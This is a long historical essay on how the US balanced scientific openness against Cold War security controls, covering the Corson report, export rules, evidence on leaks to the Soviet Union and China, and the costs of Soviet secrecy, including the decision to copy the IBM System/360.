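# Cold War settlements between scientific openness and national security controls

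## American research and its security controls up to 1982

During the Cold War, the United States government funded a large part of the country's scientific research. The scientists expected to publish their results, but the government also tried to keep militarily useful knowledge from the Soviet Union. For decades, officials managed this conflict mostly by classifying a small share of research and leaving the rest unrestricted. Around 1980 they began to use other controls as well, and universities objected.

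Two documents record the outcome of the argument. The first is the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after the panel's chair, Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. The second is National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. As Shea explained to Congress in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (2003), the directive leaves fundamental research unrestricted, and in the rare case that needs control, the government classifies it.

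Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The term excludes industrial product development and research that a company keeps to itself. Scientists do basic research without a particular use in mind, and applied research to gain new knowledge for a practical aim.

### Who paid, who did the work, and why they published

The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), under the engineer Vannevar Bush, directed military research, some of it at universities. Federal funding continued after 1945. It rose enormously after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, according to *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982), a history that a consultant to the Corson panel wrote as an appendix to its report.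 Companies did most of the development work, and universities did much of the basic research on federal grants and contracts.

By the late 1970s the government's share of research funding was shrinking. According to a U.S. Senate hearing record from those years, federal research and development spending had fallen more than 16 percent in constant dollars over a decade, mostly because of cuts in defense and space. Meanwhile companies were paying for their own work in microelectronics, robotics and cryptography, which are "dual-use" fields, with both civil and military applications. The National Academies panel observed that in some of these fields the government had lost its monopoly on new knowledge.

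University scientists publish so that others can test their results and build on them. Much of this exchange happens before publication, through drafts, seminars, conferences and private conversation. In *What price security?*, Corson gave two reasons why restrictions hit universities harder than other laboratories. Universities combine teaching with research, so restrictions that damage research also harm the next generation of scientists. They had also never set up general controls on access to information. Many of their students were foreigners. Physics Today reported in 1981 an estimate that 33 percent of that year's first-year physics graduate students were not US citizens.

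### How the government can restrict research

In 1982 officials had six instruments to hand.

- Classification is the formal marking of government information as confidential, secret or top secret. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may then see it. The government must own, produce, commission or control the information before it can classify it. Nuclear weapons information comes under a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which makes it secret from the moment it exists.
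- Export rules come in two main sets. The Commerce Department runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for goods and technology with civil and military uses, and the State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for arms. Both cover unclassified technical information as well as hardware.
- Contract terms let an agency attach conditions to the research it funds. One such condition is prepublication review, in which the researcher submits a manuscript to the agency before publishing it. A university that dislikes the terms can turn down the money.
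- Patent secrecy rests on the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. A secrecy order under the act forbids the inventor to disclose an invention and withholds the patent.
- Voluntary review has no legal force behind it. Since 1981 cryptographers had been sending papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and codebreaking service, for comment before publication.
- Visas let the State Department keep a foreign scientist out, or admit one on conditions.

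Classification bars access to everyone without a clearance, including Americans. The other controls mainly restrict foreigners or publication, and several cover what officials called "sensitive but unclassified" information, which the government wants to restrict even though it does not meet the test for classification. (Since 2010, most of it has been labeled "controlled unclassified information", or CUI.) Most of the disputes of 1980–1982 were over such information.

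Export rules caused the most trouble because a conversation can count as an export. If someone in a California laboratory releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague there, the law may treat that as an export to the colleague's country, now called a "deemed export". Before 1980 universities had little reason to think about export rules. The National Academies panel found that the State Department handled 35,800 license applications under ITAR in fiscal year 1981, and that department officials guessed universities accounted for five or ten a year at most. The panel also doubted that the Constitution would let the government use export rules to stop an American scientist from publishing at home or telling colleagues about an experiment. In 1978 a federal appeals court had already limited ITAR's controls on technical data to data directly tied to specific items on the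 official list of arms.

### From wartime secrecy to détente

OSRD adopted the armed services' classification system during the war but avoided top secret work where it could, especially on campuses, because the handling rules were so rigid. When the fighting ended, it had years of unpublished results. It kept its summary reports under tight restriction and printed only 250 copies, but it released work from the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the main American center for microwave radar. Wallerstein judged that release an enormous benefit to universities and industry at home and abroad, "including the Soviet Union".

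The Export Control Act of 1949 continued wartime trade controls in peacetime. That year the United States and its allies also set up a committee, COCOM, to coordinate limits on sales to communist countries. Relations then eased by stages. In 1958 Washington and Moscow declassified parts of their research on nuclear fusion, and in 1959 their academies of science agreed to exchange visitors. During détente, the relaxation of tensions in the 1970s, the two governments signed eleven agreements on science and technology between 1972 and 1974, and trade grew. According to Wallerstein, the Soviet side mainly wanted that trade to provide access to new high technology.

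### The Bucy report

In the mid-1970s the Pentagon asked a task force of the Defense Science Board, its outside advisory body, what technology the United States was losing. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the task force. Its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), drew on studies of airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics.

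All four study groups agreed that the thing to guard was know-how, the practical skill that people gain by taking part in the work and that papers seldom convey. A country that buys a finished machine can use it but rarely learns to make one, even by taking it apart. If its engineers are taught the process, they can go on to improve it, and nobody can take that knowledge back.

Bucy's task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by effectiveness, and those in which the supplier took a more active part ranked higher. Turnkey factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, came first, followed by licenses with extensive teaching. Commercial literature and trade exhibits came last. The task force therefore wanted the government to stop controlling most products and concentrate on the few active methods of transfer. The government would refuse any export that gave the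 buyer a revolutionary advance, but could allow one that gave only a small advance in a direction the buyer was already taking.

Among university activities, published papers closely resemble the passive channels at the bottom of the ranking, while a foreign researcher's two-year stay in a laboratory is more like the teaching near the top. The report did call for better control over the training of communist countries' citizens at advanced American institutes. But the task force drew its members from companies and government agencies, and it ranked only channels that companies use. It called the ranking "obviously arbitrary" and left out scientific exchanges, though it urged officials to watch them. The report is therefore good evidence about technologies such as jet engines and semiconductors, but much weaker evidence about research in university physics departments.

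Congress wrote the new emphasis on knowledge into the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies. The resulting list was classified and ran to many hundreds of pages, much of it about manufacturing skill. Once the controls applied to knowledge and no longer mainly to goods, they were bound to reach campuses eventually. Microelectronics hastened this because basic physics and the "recipes" for making chips were being worked out side by side.

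### Conferences, chips and the five presidents

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended détente, and within weeks the U.S. government began intervening in scientific meetings. In February 1980 the Commerce Department told the American Vacuum Society that it needed an export license to admit Soviet-bloc scientists to a conference on bubble memory, a magnetic form of data storage. The organizers withdrew the invitations, according to Physics Today's *How will revisions to export regulations affect research?*. That same month the State Department refused visas to eight Soviet scientists bound for a meeting on fusion research.

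The Pentagon next considered controls on American researchers. It was funding a program to develop very high speed integrated circuits (VHSIC) for weapons, which included unclassified research at universities. On December 12, 1980, the program's director circulated a memorandum that raised the possibility of using EAR and ITAR to regulate the release of unclassified results. It also suggested admitting only US citizens and immigrants to the research.

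The presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California answered on February 27, 1981, in a letter to the secretaries of commerce, state and defense, which Kennedy sent on the group's behalf (*Letter from Five University Presidents*, Kennedy 1981). The presidents feared that, read literally, the rules would stop professors from lecturing on the covered subjects with foreign students in the room, hiring foreigners in their laboratories, and publishing. Universities would in effect be unable to admit foreigners to graduate study in those fields. Universities also lacked the staff and structure to enforce such rules.

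Their larger argument was that restricting the flow of information would damage the system that had produced the American lead and soon "leave us with nothing to protect". They wrote that the only realistic way to contain the chip research was to classify the whole program, but they thought this would be self-defeating because most university scientists would change fields rather than work under such constraints. In the meantime, they proposed that the Pentagon do the most sensitive parts in its own classified facilities and leave unclassified campus work alone.

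Much of this was a forecast based on how the regulations could be interpreted, and the presidents had few actual cases. But the Commerce Department had already told at least one university to bar certain foreign scholars from sponsored research, and Physics Today described a university that withdrew a visitor's invitation because it thought the license conditions were unfair and too hard to enforce. The Pentagon responded by convening a task force under William Perry, a former under secretary of defense, which recommended no controls on basic research.

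### Inman's warning

Official attitudes were hardening nonetheless. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made its case publicly in April 1982, in a report that opens the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). It described a "massive, well planned, and well managed" Soviet effort to acquire Western technology, involving several thousand collection officers. But it attributed the overwhelming majority of the militarily significant acquisitions to Soviet and East European intelligence services. That finding supports better counterintelligence at least as much as it supports limits on scientific publishing.

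Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director and a former head of the NSA, had raised the matter with scientists on January 7, 1982, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). In *Classifying Science*, Inman (1982) proposed that peer review include potential harm to the nation, both before research began and before publication. He named computer hardware and software, electronics, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing procedures as fields where publication could do harm. The system would be voluntary, like the NSA's arrangement with cryptographers, with quick appeals and suitable compensation for those it restricted. He pointed out that professors accept limits on publication when a corporate sponsor wants to protect a trade secret, and he did not see why national security should count for less.

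Inman warned in the speech that if scientists refused, there would be a "tidal wave" of public outrage followed by restrictive laws, according to a Washington Post story reposted in *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (Gilmore, 1994). Scientists heard this as a threat. Inman explained his motives more mildly to *Physics Today*, saying that government regulates without subtlety or the needed exceptions, so he would rather work with ideas from people in the field.

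William Carey, the executive officer of the AAAS, objected in a reply printed beside Inman's article that the proposal had no limits and could cover every discipline. He contrasted "security by achievement" with "security by concealment". Inman later conceded to two House subcommittees that scientific papers were only a very small part of the problem, the reporter Philip Hilts noted, but he repeated the warning.

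In April 1982 President Reagan signed an order that widened the government's power to classify. It exempted basic research, but that exemption appeared only in the final draft. The largest intervention at a meeting came in August, when the Defense Department blocked papers at a conference of optical engineers in San Diego with less than ten days' notice. It considered them too sensitive for an audience that included Soviet scientists, and more than 150 of 626 papers were withdrawn by Wallerstein's count. Ackland and Atlas (1982), in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, described a professor whom officials ordered at the last minute not to present two papers. Corson expected many of the papers to be cleared after all and published in the proceedings, which suggests that officials had acted before deciding what was dangerous.

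By then his panel was finishing its work. It would conclude that open scientific communication accounted for a small share of damaging leaks, and that apart from classified work only a few "gray areas" of research warranted restriction.

### The decisions a settlement has to make

A government weighing scientific openness against national security first has to measure how much an adversary gains from open research and how much secrecy would harm its own side. It can then decide which research to restrict. After that it has to choose the controls, including whether to restrict unclassified work at all and how to use prepublication review and secrecy orders. It also has to decide who may take part, especially whether foreign nationals may, and whether secret work belongs on a campus, in a separate laboratory or inside a company. Its choice of which open research to fund matters too, because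 funding shapes a field as surely as restriction does.

Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, raise these decisions again. Their work is dual-use, as microelectronics was, and the step from research to product is short. But private money pays for most of it and the companies never publish much of what they find, so research contracts give the government little control and there is no obvious point at which to start classification. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are also a new target for theft, because anyone with a copy can run the model without knowing how to build it. The Corson panel offers limited help here because it concentrated on research that the government supported. Corson wrote in 1983 that there were important questions about industry "that we have not addressed at all".

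## Finding out how much leaks through open research

The Corson panel first tried to find out how much harm open research had done, both in absolute terms and compared with losses from all other sources. The intelligence agencies had only just started to study this. Their joint committee on technology transfer received its assignment in late 1981 and had not yet organized its data to show how much of the loss came from scientists.

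The whole panel heard secret-level briefings from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the joint committee, and discussed each at length. Six members with the highest clearances then met with intelligence officials twice more, on May 5 and June 21, 1982, for "all-source" briefings, which could include material too sensitive for the other members. *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) gave an unclassified version of what the six learned.

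### From a laboratory to a weapon

The National Academies panel divided a harmful leak into four steps, and the evidence was weakest on the later ones.

1. An adversary tries to get the information. The agencies had fairly extensive evidence of Soviet attempts.
2. The information reaches the adversary. The agencies had good records of some isolated but significant losses, none of which involved open scientific communication.
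3. The adversary's engineers work the information into their own technology. Evidence of how well Soviet engineers did this was incomplete and conflicting.
4. The adversary's armed forces become stronger as a result. Here the agencies had mostly fragments.

Leaked information harms national security only at the last step, when the Soviet military uses it. The panel most wanted to measure this step but knew the least about it. To estimate the damage from any one channel, analysts would have to trace information from its American origin into a particular Soviet weapon, and do this often enough to generalize. The panel thought such tracing would be difficult even inside one country, where a researcher can interview everyone involved.

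The panel's table lists 17 channels, 11 overt and 6 covert. The overt channels include legal purchases, licenses and patents, turnkey factories, joint ventures, trade shows and conferences, academic exchanges, and published literature. The covert ones include illegal purchases, diversion through third countries, bribery, and industrial espionage. Unlike Bucy's task force, the panel included academic exchanges, but it did not rank the channels.

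Researchers hold four types of information that a foreign government might want: scientific theory, knowledge of who is making progress in which field, information embodied in equipment, and know-how. Theory and knowledge of progress spread through papers and conversation, while equipment has to cross a border. Know-how passes mostly through long research visits, and the intelligence agencies counted it among their leading concerns. If the agencies were right, reviewing manuscripts would do little to keep know-how from leaking, and the terms of those visits would matter more.

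### The numbers

The panel took its main figures from testimony that Admiral Inman gave to a Senate subcommittee on May 11, 1982. Inman said that Soviet and East European intelligence organizations had obtained about 70 percent of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union acquired. He said most of the rest came from legal purchases and from publications that other Soviet organizations collected, and only "a small percentage" came from dealings with scientists and students. Deutch and colleagues, who had seen the most sensitive material, agreed that the academic share was very small. Inman was then urging scientists to accept review of their papers, so he had no obvious motive to understate the academic share.

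These percentages sort acquisitions by who collected them, so they are limited evidence of how much leaked through open research. The intelligence organizations used overt methods as well as covert ones, and American journals mailed home by an officer would presumably count toward the 70 percent. The "small percentage" covers direct contact with scientists and students, and is a poor measure of what Soviet engineers learned by reading. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people, perhaps 100,000, to sift unclassified technical material from abroad. Deutch and colleagues doubted that this was an effective way to transfer technology, but they accepted that open basic research had added to Soviet scientific knowledge.

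Representatives of all the intelligence agencies met the panel, and none could offer specific evidence that information from American academic sources had damaged national security. The serious losses they could trace came from espionage, illegal trade, and foreign buyers who passed equipment on. In microelectronics alone, the Soviet bloc had acquired hundreds of pieces of equipment for preparing the silicon wafers used to make chips.

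The limited evidence from universities almost always concerned Soviet-bloc visitors who abused their status as guests. Some studied subjects outside the agreed field, could not account for their time, or tried to get around travel limits. In one or two incidents a visitor clearly broke the law. The panel could not connect any of these episodes to an identifiable Soviet weapon. Some of the suspicions were weak. Intelligence officers had treated long hours in the library as a warning sign, and Deutch and colleagues remarked that most American researchers would look suspect on their own campuses by that standard. They also criticized some scientists for filing reports on foreign visitors late or not at all, even when a government contract required them.

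These low losses occurred under existing controls. Since the mid-1950s an interagency committee called COMEX had advised the State Department on proposed visits by students and scholars from communist countries. It formally reviewed about 7 percent of the programs it screened and judged that about a third of those, or a little over 2 percent of the total, posed significant problems. Usually the government suggested a change to the program or itinerary and the visit went ahead. Deutch and colleagues partly credited this screening for the small losses, so their evidence cannot show how much would have leaked without it. American participants in the exchanges also brought back significant information about Soviet military technology.

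### What the panel could not know

The panel acknowledged that people could interpret its negative finding in different ways. The agencies had concentrated on the larger channels and, apart from communist visitors, had not looked closely at open communication. Deutch and colleagues called the search for academic losses a "needle in the haystack" problem. Finding nothing in such a weak search proves little. Still, officials who wanted tighter controls had every reason to show the panel their best evidence, and the panel had the clearances to see it. It seems unlikely that these officials knew of a large loss and didn't mention it.

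The agencies replied that the past was a poor guide. They expected universities to become a larger target because the Soviet Union was putting more effort into emerging technologies and universities were doing more work in those areas, especially on manufacturing processes. They also expected tighter controls elsewhere to push Soviet collectors toward campuses.

The panel did not think anyone could yet make a useful forecast. It argued that basic science would help the Soviet military only in the long run, and that Soviet scientists could get much of it from other countries anyway. The other channels were also far from closed. Deutch and colleagues gave the agencies' argument more weight. They warned that the lack of detected losses did not rule out serious ones later, particularly if universities moved further into work with direct military uses. For anyone applying the panel's findings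 to a later period, whether universities have made that move matters more than the percentages.

### Counting joint papers with China

*Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, looked for papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese collaborators. It found about 1,400. Over 700 of them involved institutions in what the committee calls China's "defense research and industrial base". Investigators identified those ties mainly from Chinese-language sources.

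The committee defines that base broadly, to include military bodies, state weapons companies, designated defense laboratories and every university that China's defense-industry agency helps to administer. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is one of these universities, so a paper with any co-author there would count. The committee's examples include two papers on neural mechanisms and a study of hydrogen detonation funded by a Navy grant for research on very fast projectiles entering water.

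The count does show that Pentagon-funded researchers were still working with Chinese military institutions, including some on US government restricted lists. This is useful information for a government that thought such contact had stopped. Defense Department policy often allowed these collaborations at the time, though officials have since tightened the rules.

A count of joint papers is much weaker evidence of damage. A joint paper shows that people had contact, and so a chance to pass something on. It does not show who taught whom, or whether the coauthors shared a laboratory for years or only exchanged a sample and a few emails. Any Chinese weapons engineer can read the finished paper, whoever wrote it, so any additional loss would have to come from know-how or from seeing results early. The committee argues that joint work gives China both, along with a view of what the Pentagon is choosing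 to fund. That is plausible, but counting papers does not measure it. It would also help to know how many papers the Pentagon funded in total over those two years, and what the American side learned from its partners.

The data also have problems. The report cites "over 700" papers involving defense institutions, but the press release, the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), cites "approximately 800". The report mentions over 300 grants, but an Associated Press story in The Mining Journal (2025) gave some 700, worth more than $2.5 billion. That sum appears to be the full value of the grants, which would include work that had no Chinese partner. Many of the grants also began before June 2023. COGR (2025), which represents research universities, mentioned concerns about the accuracy of the committee's data but did not explain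 them, so it is hard to judge how serious any errors are.

### Cases of claimed military gain

The individual cases in the Select Committee on the CCP's report are better evidence of damage than the total. One comes close to tracing a leak through all four steps. In 2006 a Duke University laboratory with Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. A Chinese doctoral student encouraged the group to collaborate with a laboratory in China, and allegedly transferred proprietary research there without Duke's knowledge. By 2018, according to the committee, Chinese state media were reporting mass production of such materials for stealth, probably for the J-20 fighter. If the account is right, the leak came from someone inside the laboratory, which fits the Corson panel's description of know-how, and reviewing Duke's publications would probably not have stopped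 it.

The evidence in the other cases has larger gaps. A second case at Duke concerns a professor who co-directed a joint laboratory with a Chinese military university. Two Chinese researchers who had studied with the professor worked on defense projects in China. The committee concludes that expertise in hypersonic flight "likely" reached the Chinese military, but it does not trace a specific result to a weapon. In another case, a scientist at the Carnegie Institution led a team at a Chinese laboratory while working on research funded by the US government. Chinese news articles claimed that the team's work on nitrogen would make a new generation of nuclear weapons possible, but the committee cites no technical evidence for this.

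The committee also obtained a document attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which credits an American professor with helping China develop materials for advanced weapons. An official Chinese body is a better source than a news story, but the document reads like a testimonial, and the passages the committee printed do not identify a weapon. According to those passages, China still lagged in coatings for turbine blades.

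Even so, officials in 1982 had nothing comparable to show the Corson panel. The cases weaken the assumption that academic leaks are harmless, although they cannot show how common harmful leaks are. The Select Committee on the CCP's companion report, *From Ph.D. to PLA* (People's Liberation Army), uses them to argue that calling research "fundamental" does not make it safe. This is a reasonable objection to treating the label as proof of low risk, but how much it should change policy depends on how strong the evidence for the cases is.

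### The Pentagon's damage assessment

In a memorandum of December 9, 2025, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the department would conduct a damage assessment of selected cases from reports by the Select Committee on the CCP. The assessment was to start within 45 days, according to the committee's *ICYMI* (2026). The Department of War's own announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, promised "coordinated assessments" of cases that congressional committees had raised.

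In such a study, investigators could go beyond counting papers by asking the American researchers what they shared and when, finding out whether China could have learned it elsewhere, and looking for signs of it in Chinese weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026, more than ten months after the deadline for starting the study. It may have produced a classified assessment, as the Corson subpanel did.

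The government has released much other information about university ties to China. In October 2026 the Select Committee on the CCP published more than 700 pages of investigative records from the National Science Foundation, a major federal funder of university research. According to the committee's *How to Stop China's Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026), the records document researchers who failed to disclose Chinese appointments, pay and membership in recruitment programs. Concealment gives investigators good reason to look harder at a researcher, but it does not establish what information the researcher passed on.

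In August the Pentagon also ordered 30 universities to review their foreign partnerships within two weeks or risk losing funds. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She also worried that universities would be held liable for partnerships older than the government's list of risky institutions (Hollingsworth 2026, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*).

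The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026). Some were precautionary and involved partners that were not on the list. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026) described the same result as the end of more than 80 collaborations with "Chinese entities of concern". Neither account estimates how much those partnerships had harmed the United States or mentions the damage assessment.

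## Judging the cost of secrecy from Soviet science and computing

Secrecy also has costs for the country that imposes it. The Soviet Union restricted its own scientists far more than the United States did, so it is an obvious place to look for those costs. The Corson panel's sponsors commissioned a study from Arthur Alexander, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. Alexander did not have time to do new research for *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (1982), so he drew together earlier studies and the accounts of Soviet and émigré scientists. The study describes how secrecy hampered Soviet researchers but does not estimate the cost. Alexander listed the direct and indirect costs of control among the questions still to be answered.

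### How Soviet officials divided up knowledge

Soviet officials released information only to people who needed it for their work. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2017) wrote in *Secrecy and State Capacity* that nobody had a right to know anything. The Bolsheviks developed this habit as an underground party and wrote it into the rules of government in the 1920s.

Every enterprise and agency had a "first department", which kept the secret papers under the supervision of the KGB, the security police. *Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison 2013) traces such papers from creation to disposal. "Top secret" covered state secrets, whose loss could harm the whole country, and "secret" covered matters that could harm a single agency. Clerks tracked both equally closely. A typist made a fixed number of carbon copies and noted on the back where each one went. The KGB decided what level of secrets each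 government employee could see, and being refused clearance blocked promotion.

Scientists who did military work could rarely travel abroad. At the Paris Air Show, a designer from the Yakovlev aircraft bureau told Alexander that only people on the bureau's civilian projects could make the trip. Publishing was somewhat easier, although papers from military-sponsored research were difficult to clear. Papers had to pass several checks, the last of them by the state censor. Some authors disguised who had paid for the work, or tried a journal whose editors did not know the publishing rules for their field.

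Other barriers came from the way the government organized research. Institutes did the research, design bureaus turned it into products, and factories made them. Each answered to different managers under different rules. Nine ministries produced weapons, and Russians joked that hostile countries negotiated more easily than ministries did. Some weapons laboratories were in closed cities, which outsiders needed permission to enter. Civilian scientists could work on a military problem without a clearance because the sponsor stated it in abstract form. Sometimes they sent the answer to a postbox number and never learned who had asked.

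### How the barriers slow research

The simplest harm from secrecy is duplicated work. Engineers save time when they know who else has tried a project and what failed. If those results are secret, they may repeat the failures, and they cannot phone the person who would have warned them. Soviet writers on science envied the West's "invisible colleges", the informal networks in which specialists call, write to and visit one another. A scientist cut off from colleagues misses their know-how as well as their papers. Alexander thought Soviet secrecy strongly impeded these informal exchanges, but did not count duplicated projects.

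Secrecy also protects bad work, because few people can read it and find the mistakes. A weak researcher can build a career on results that outsiders would have rejected. Good scientists notice the low standard and stay away, which lowers it further. Some Soviet scientists described military research this way. Others disagreed, and Alexander concluded only that the problem was serious enough to take into account.

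Finally, useful results may never reach civilians. A scientist who solves an abstract problem for an unknown client cannot suggest other uses for the answer, and factory managers who could use it do not know it exists. But military and civilian research were not completely separate. Civilian laboratories took military contracts partly to obtain scarce equipment, which they then used for their own research. According to former Soviet scientists, almost half the institutes of the Academy of Sciences, the main body for basic research, had done some military work.

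The National Academies panel accepted that compartmentalization made it harder for Soviet engineers to absorb foreign technology. It listed this alongside designers' weak incentives to innovate and the size of the collection effort, and did not try to separate the effects of the three factors.

### Counting the paperwork

After the Soviet collapse, historians could examine the records. Harrison used the Lithuanian KGB archive's catalog, which describes each file. He excluded files on individual cases and sorted the 3,433 management files by keyword. Of the 1,003 opened between 1954 and 1982, 34 percent were about keeping track of secret documents. Ordinary police work came next, at 20 percent.

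The burden was so large partly because the records of secret documents were themselves secret. Clerks had to register the logbooks, then list them in inventories that also had to be registered. When one Lithuanian KGB office changed hands in 1965, it had 2,600 pages of correspondence ledgers and 1,400 pages of documents in its files. In 1973 the Lithuanian KGB sent or received 1.3 million secret and top secret items, about 1,000 per employee.

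For comparison, Harrison calculated that the US departments of Defense, State and Justice spent $5.7 billion protecting classified information in 2010, or 3.1 percent of the cost of the activities concerned, which was mostly pay. On these figures, the Soviet burden was about ten times heavier.

The comparison is rough because it sets a share of files from the Cold War against a share of spending decades later. A file count also doesn't measure how officials spent their hours, and it depends on what the archivists kept. The share jumps to 71 percent for 1983–1991, largely because 249 ledgers happened to survive from 1984 and 1985. If clerks had burned most of the earlier ledgers, as Harrison suspects, 34 percent is too low for the KGB. Other agencies had more unclassified business, so their share was probably lower. None of this work was research, and a physics institute may have lost much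 less time to paperwork but much more to conversations that never took place.

A sudden change in the law gives better evidence of how secrecy affected cooperation. In 1947 Stalin unexpectedly imposed severe penalties on officials who disclosed secrets by accident or through carelessness. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* (2023) follows the reaction among officials, including those who ran the labor camps, whose locations were secret. According to the book, frightened officials stopped sharing information that their colleagues needed for routine work and concentrated on protecting themselves. Business slowed, then recovered. Because the penalties changed abruptly, it is easier to blame secrecy for the slowdown than for the long-run weakness of Soviet industry. But the recovery suggests that officials found ways to work under harsh rules.

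Harrison found that secrecy did longer-lasting damage to the selection of managers and to what leaders knew. KGB vetting of managers favored loyalty over competence, and by the last years of the Soviet state even its top leaders apparently did not know how much it spent on defense.

### The decision to copy the IBM System/360

Computing is a good test of the harm done by secrecy because it had both military and civilian uses and the Soviet Union fell far behind in it. In September 1950 Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who directed a leading computer institute in Moscow, told the staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans and had to catch up within five. Gerovitch (2001), in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*, argues that nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and missile defense then took so much of the available computing that little remained for civilians. Military secrecy reinforced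 the division between military and civilian computing.

By the mid-1960s Soviet factories were making several incompatible computers. IBM had just brought out the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that shared one architecture (the instructions and interfaces that programs rely on). A customer could run a program written for a small machine on a large one. The Soviet economic plan for 1966 called for a similar family, which became known as Ryad ("row").

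V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, described the choice of model in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn urged designers to copy a foreign architecture exactly so that it would run foreign programs. Soviet programmers had barely begun to write operating systems and other basic software for civilian machines. Copying the architecture would give them a large stock of programs at once. With a different design, even a better one, they would have to write everything themselves.

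Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026), in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, used declassified party and government records to reconstruct the official debate. Officials considered putting all their resources into Soviet designs, buying advanced machines to copy, or buying licenses that came with documents, equipment and software. The radio industry ministry successfully argued for licenses, which looked cheapest and fastest. A decree of December 30, 1967, ordered a major expansion. Planners expected 24,300 computers by 1975, along with 40 new factories and the reconstruction of 56 others.

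Soviet negotiators discussed licenses with the British company ICL and the German company Siemens, whose machines resembled IBM's, but never obtained them because the foreign currency did not arrive in time. An American embargo ruled out buying from IBM. However, Soviet bookshops already sold translated IBM manuals, and no other company's machines were as completely documented. By Levin's account, officials finally settled on the System/360 at the end of 1969.

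The date of the decision is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior official of the Soviet Academy had leaked the decision to the journal, a RAND publication, at least five years before the official date of December 1969. The CIA also thought that work on some models had started before the final decision. Levin's account is compatible with an early preference for IBM that became policy over several years, though the leak would put the start earlier than Levin does.

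### How much secrecy had to do with it

From their archival research, Bodrova and colleagues concluded that officials copied because the country was falling behind, copying had worked before, and the government wanted quick results while it moved money into Siberian oil and gas. Secrecy was not among the causes they found. In an earlier article, *How IBM Won* (2025), Bodrova and Kalinov also blamed officials who put their own departments first and ignored leading scientists' alternatives.

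Secrecy could still have contributed indirectly. If Soviet programmers had been able to share their work freely, the country might have had more domestic software worth keeping and less reason to borrow IBM's. Harrison notes that the state kept early digital technology from anyone it did not consider completely reliable, which would have meant fewer programmers and fewer programs. This is plausible, but none of these histories measures how much software the country lost as a result.

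Rivalry among institutes explains more of what happened. Each design team thought its own machine still had a future. When M. K. Sulim, the official behind Ryad, tried to merge several Moscow institutes into one center, their managers refused, partly because they feared losing their independence, as Levin recalled in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*. The rivals already knew about one another's computers and argued about them in commissions, so more openness would not obviously have made them cooperate.

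The country's leaders also knew how far behind the computer industry was, because scientists, ministries and Soviet embassies had told them. Some of the frankest criticism circulated in letters marked "secret", which reached the Central Committee but not the public. With defense spending, by contrast, the leaders themselves lacked the figures. Public criticism might have forced them to protect the computer budget, but it is hard to see how it could have done so in the Soviet system.

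The planned economy visibly damaged the project once it began. In 1968 the United States made 22 times as many computers as the Soviet Union, with 65 times the combined power. By mid-1969 the Soviet government had cut funding for new computer factories to little more than a third of the planned amount. Ministries reported exceeding the 1971 plan for computing equipment by 14 percent in rubles, mainly because factories supplied more parts to others in their own ministry and made extra small machines. But they produced only 5 of the 20 planned R-20s, one of the first Ryad models. Factories delivered integrated circuits six to eight months late, and six R-20s received in 1972 stood idle because they arrived without software.

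Soviet officials remained secretive about the Ryad computers, even though anyone could read about the American model they were copied from in a Moscow bookshop. In November 1971 A. S. Frolov, who directed the center coordinating Ryad among the socialist countries, complained to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that a brochure at a Bulgarian trade fair had published the technical characteristics of every machine in the series.

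Levin, who had helped make the decision to copy, defended it. Soviet users got much better software than they would otherwise have had, and Levin thought the project raised standards across the industry. But copying tends to leave the copier behind, because the original keeps advancing. Soviet engineers in several fields told Alexander's sources that reproducing a foreign device set back their own work by almost as many years as the copying took. Alexander warned that this complaint could be self-serving, since others were comparing these engineers unfavorably with Americans.

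### The computer network that the ministries resisted

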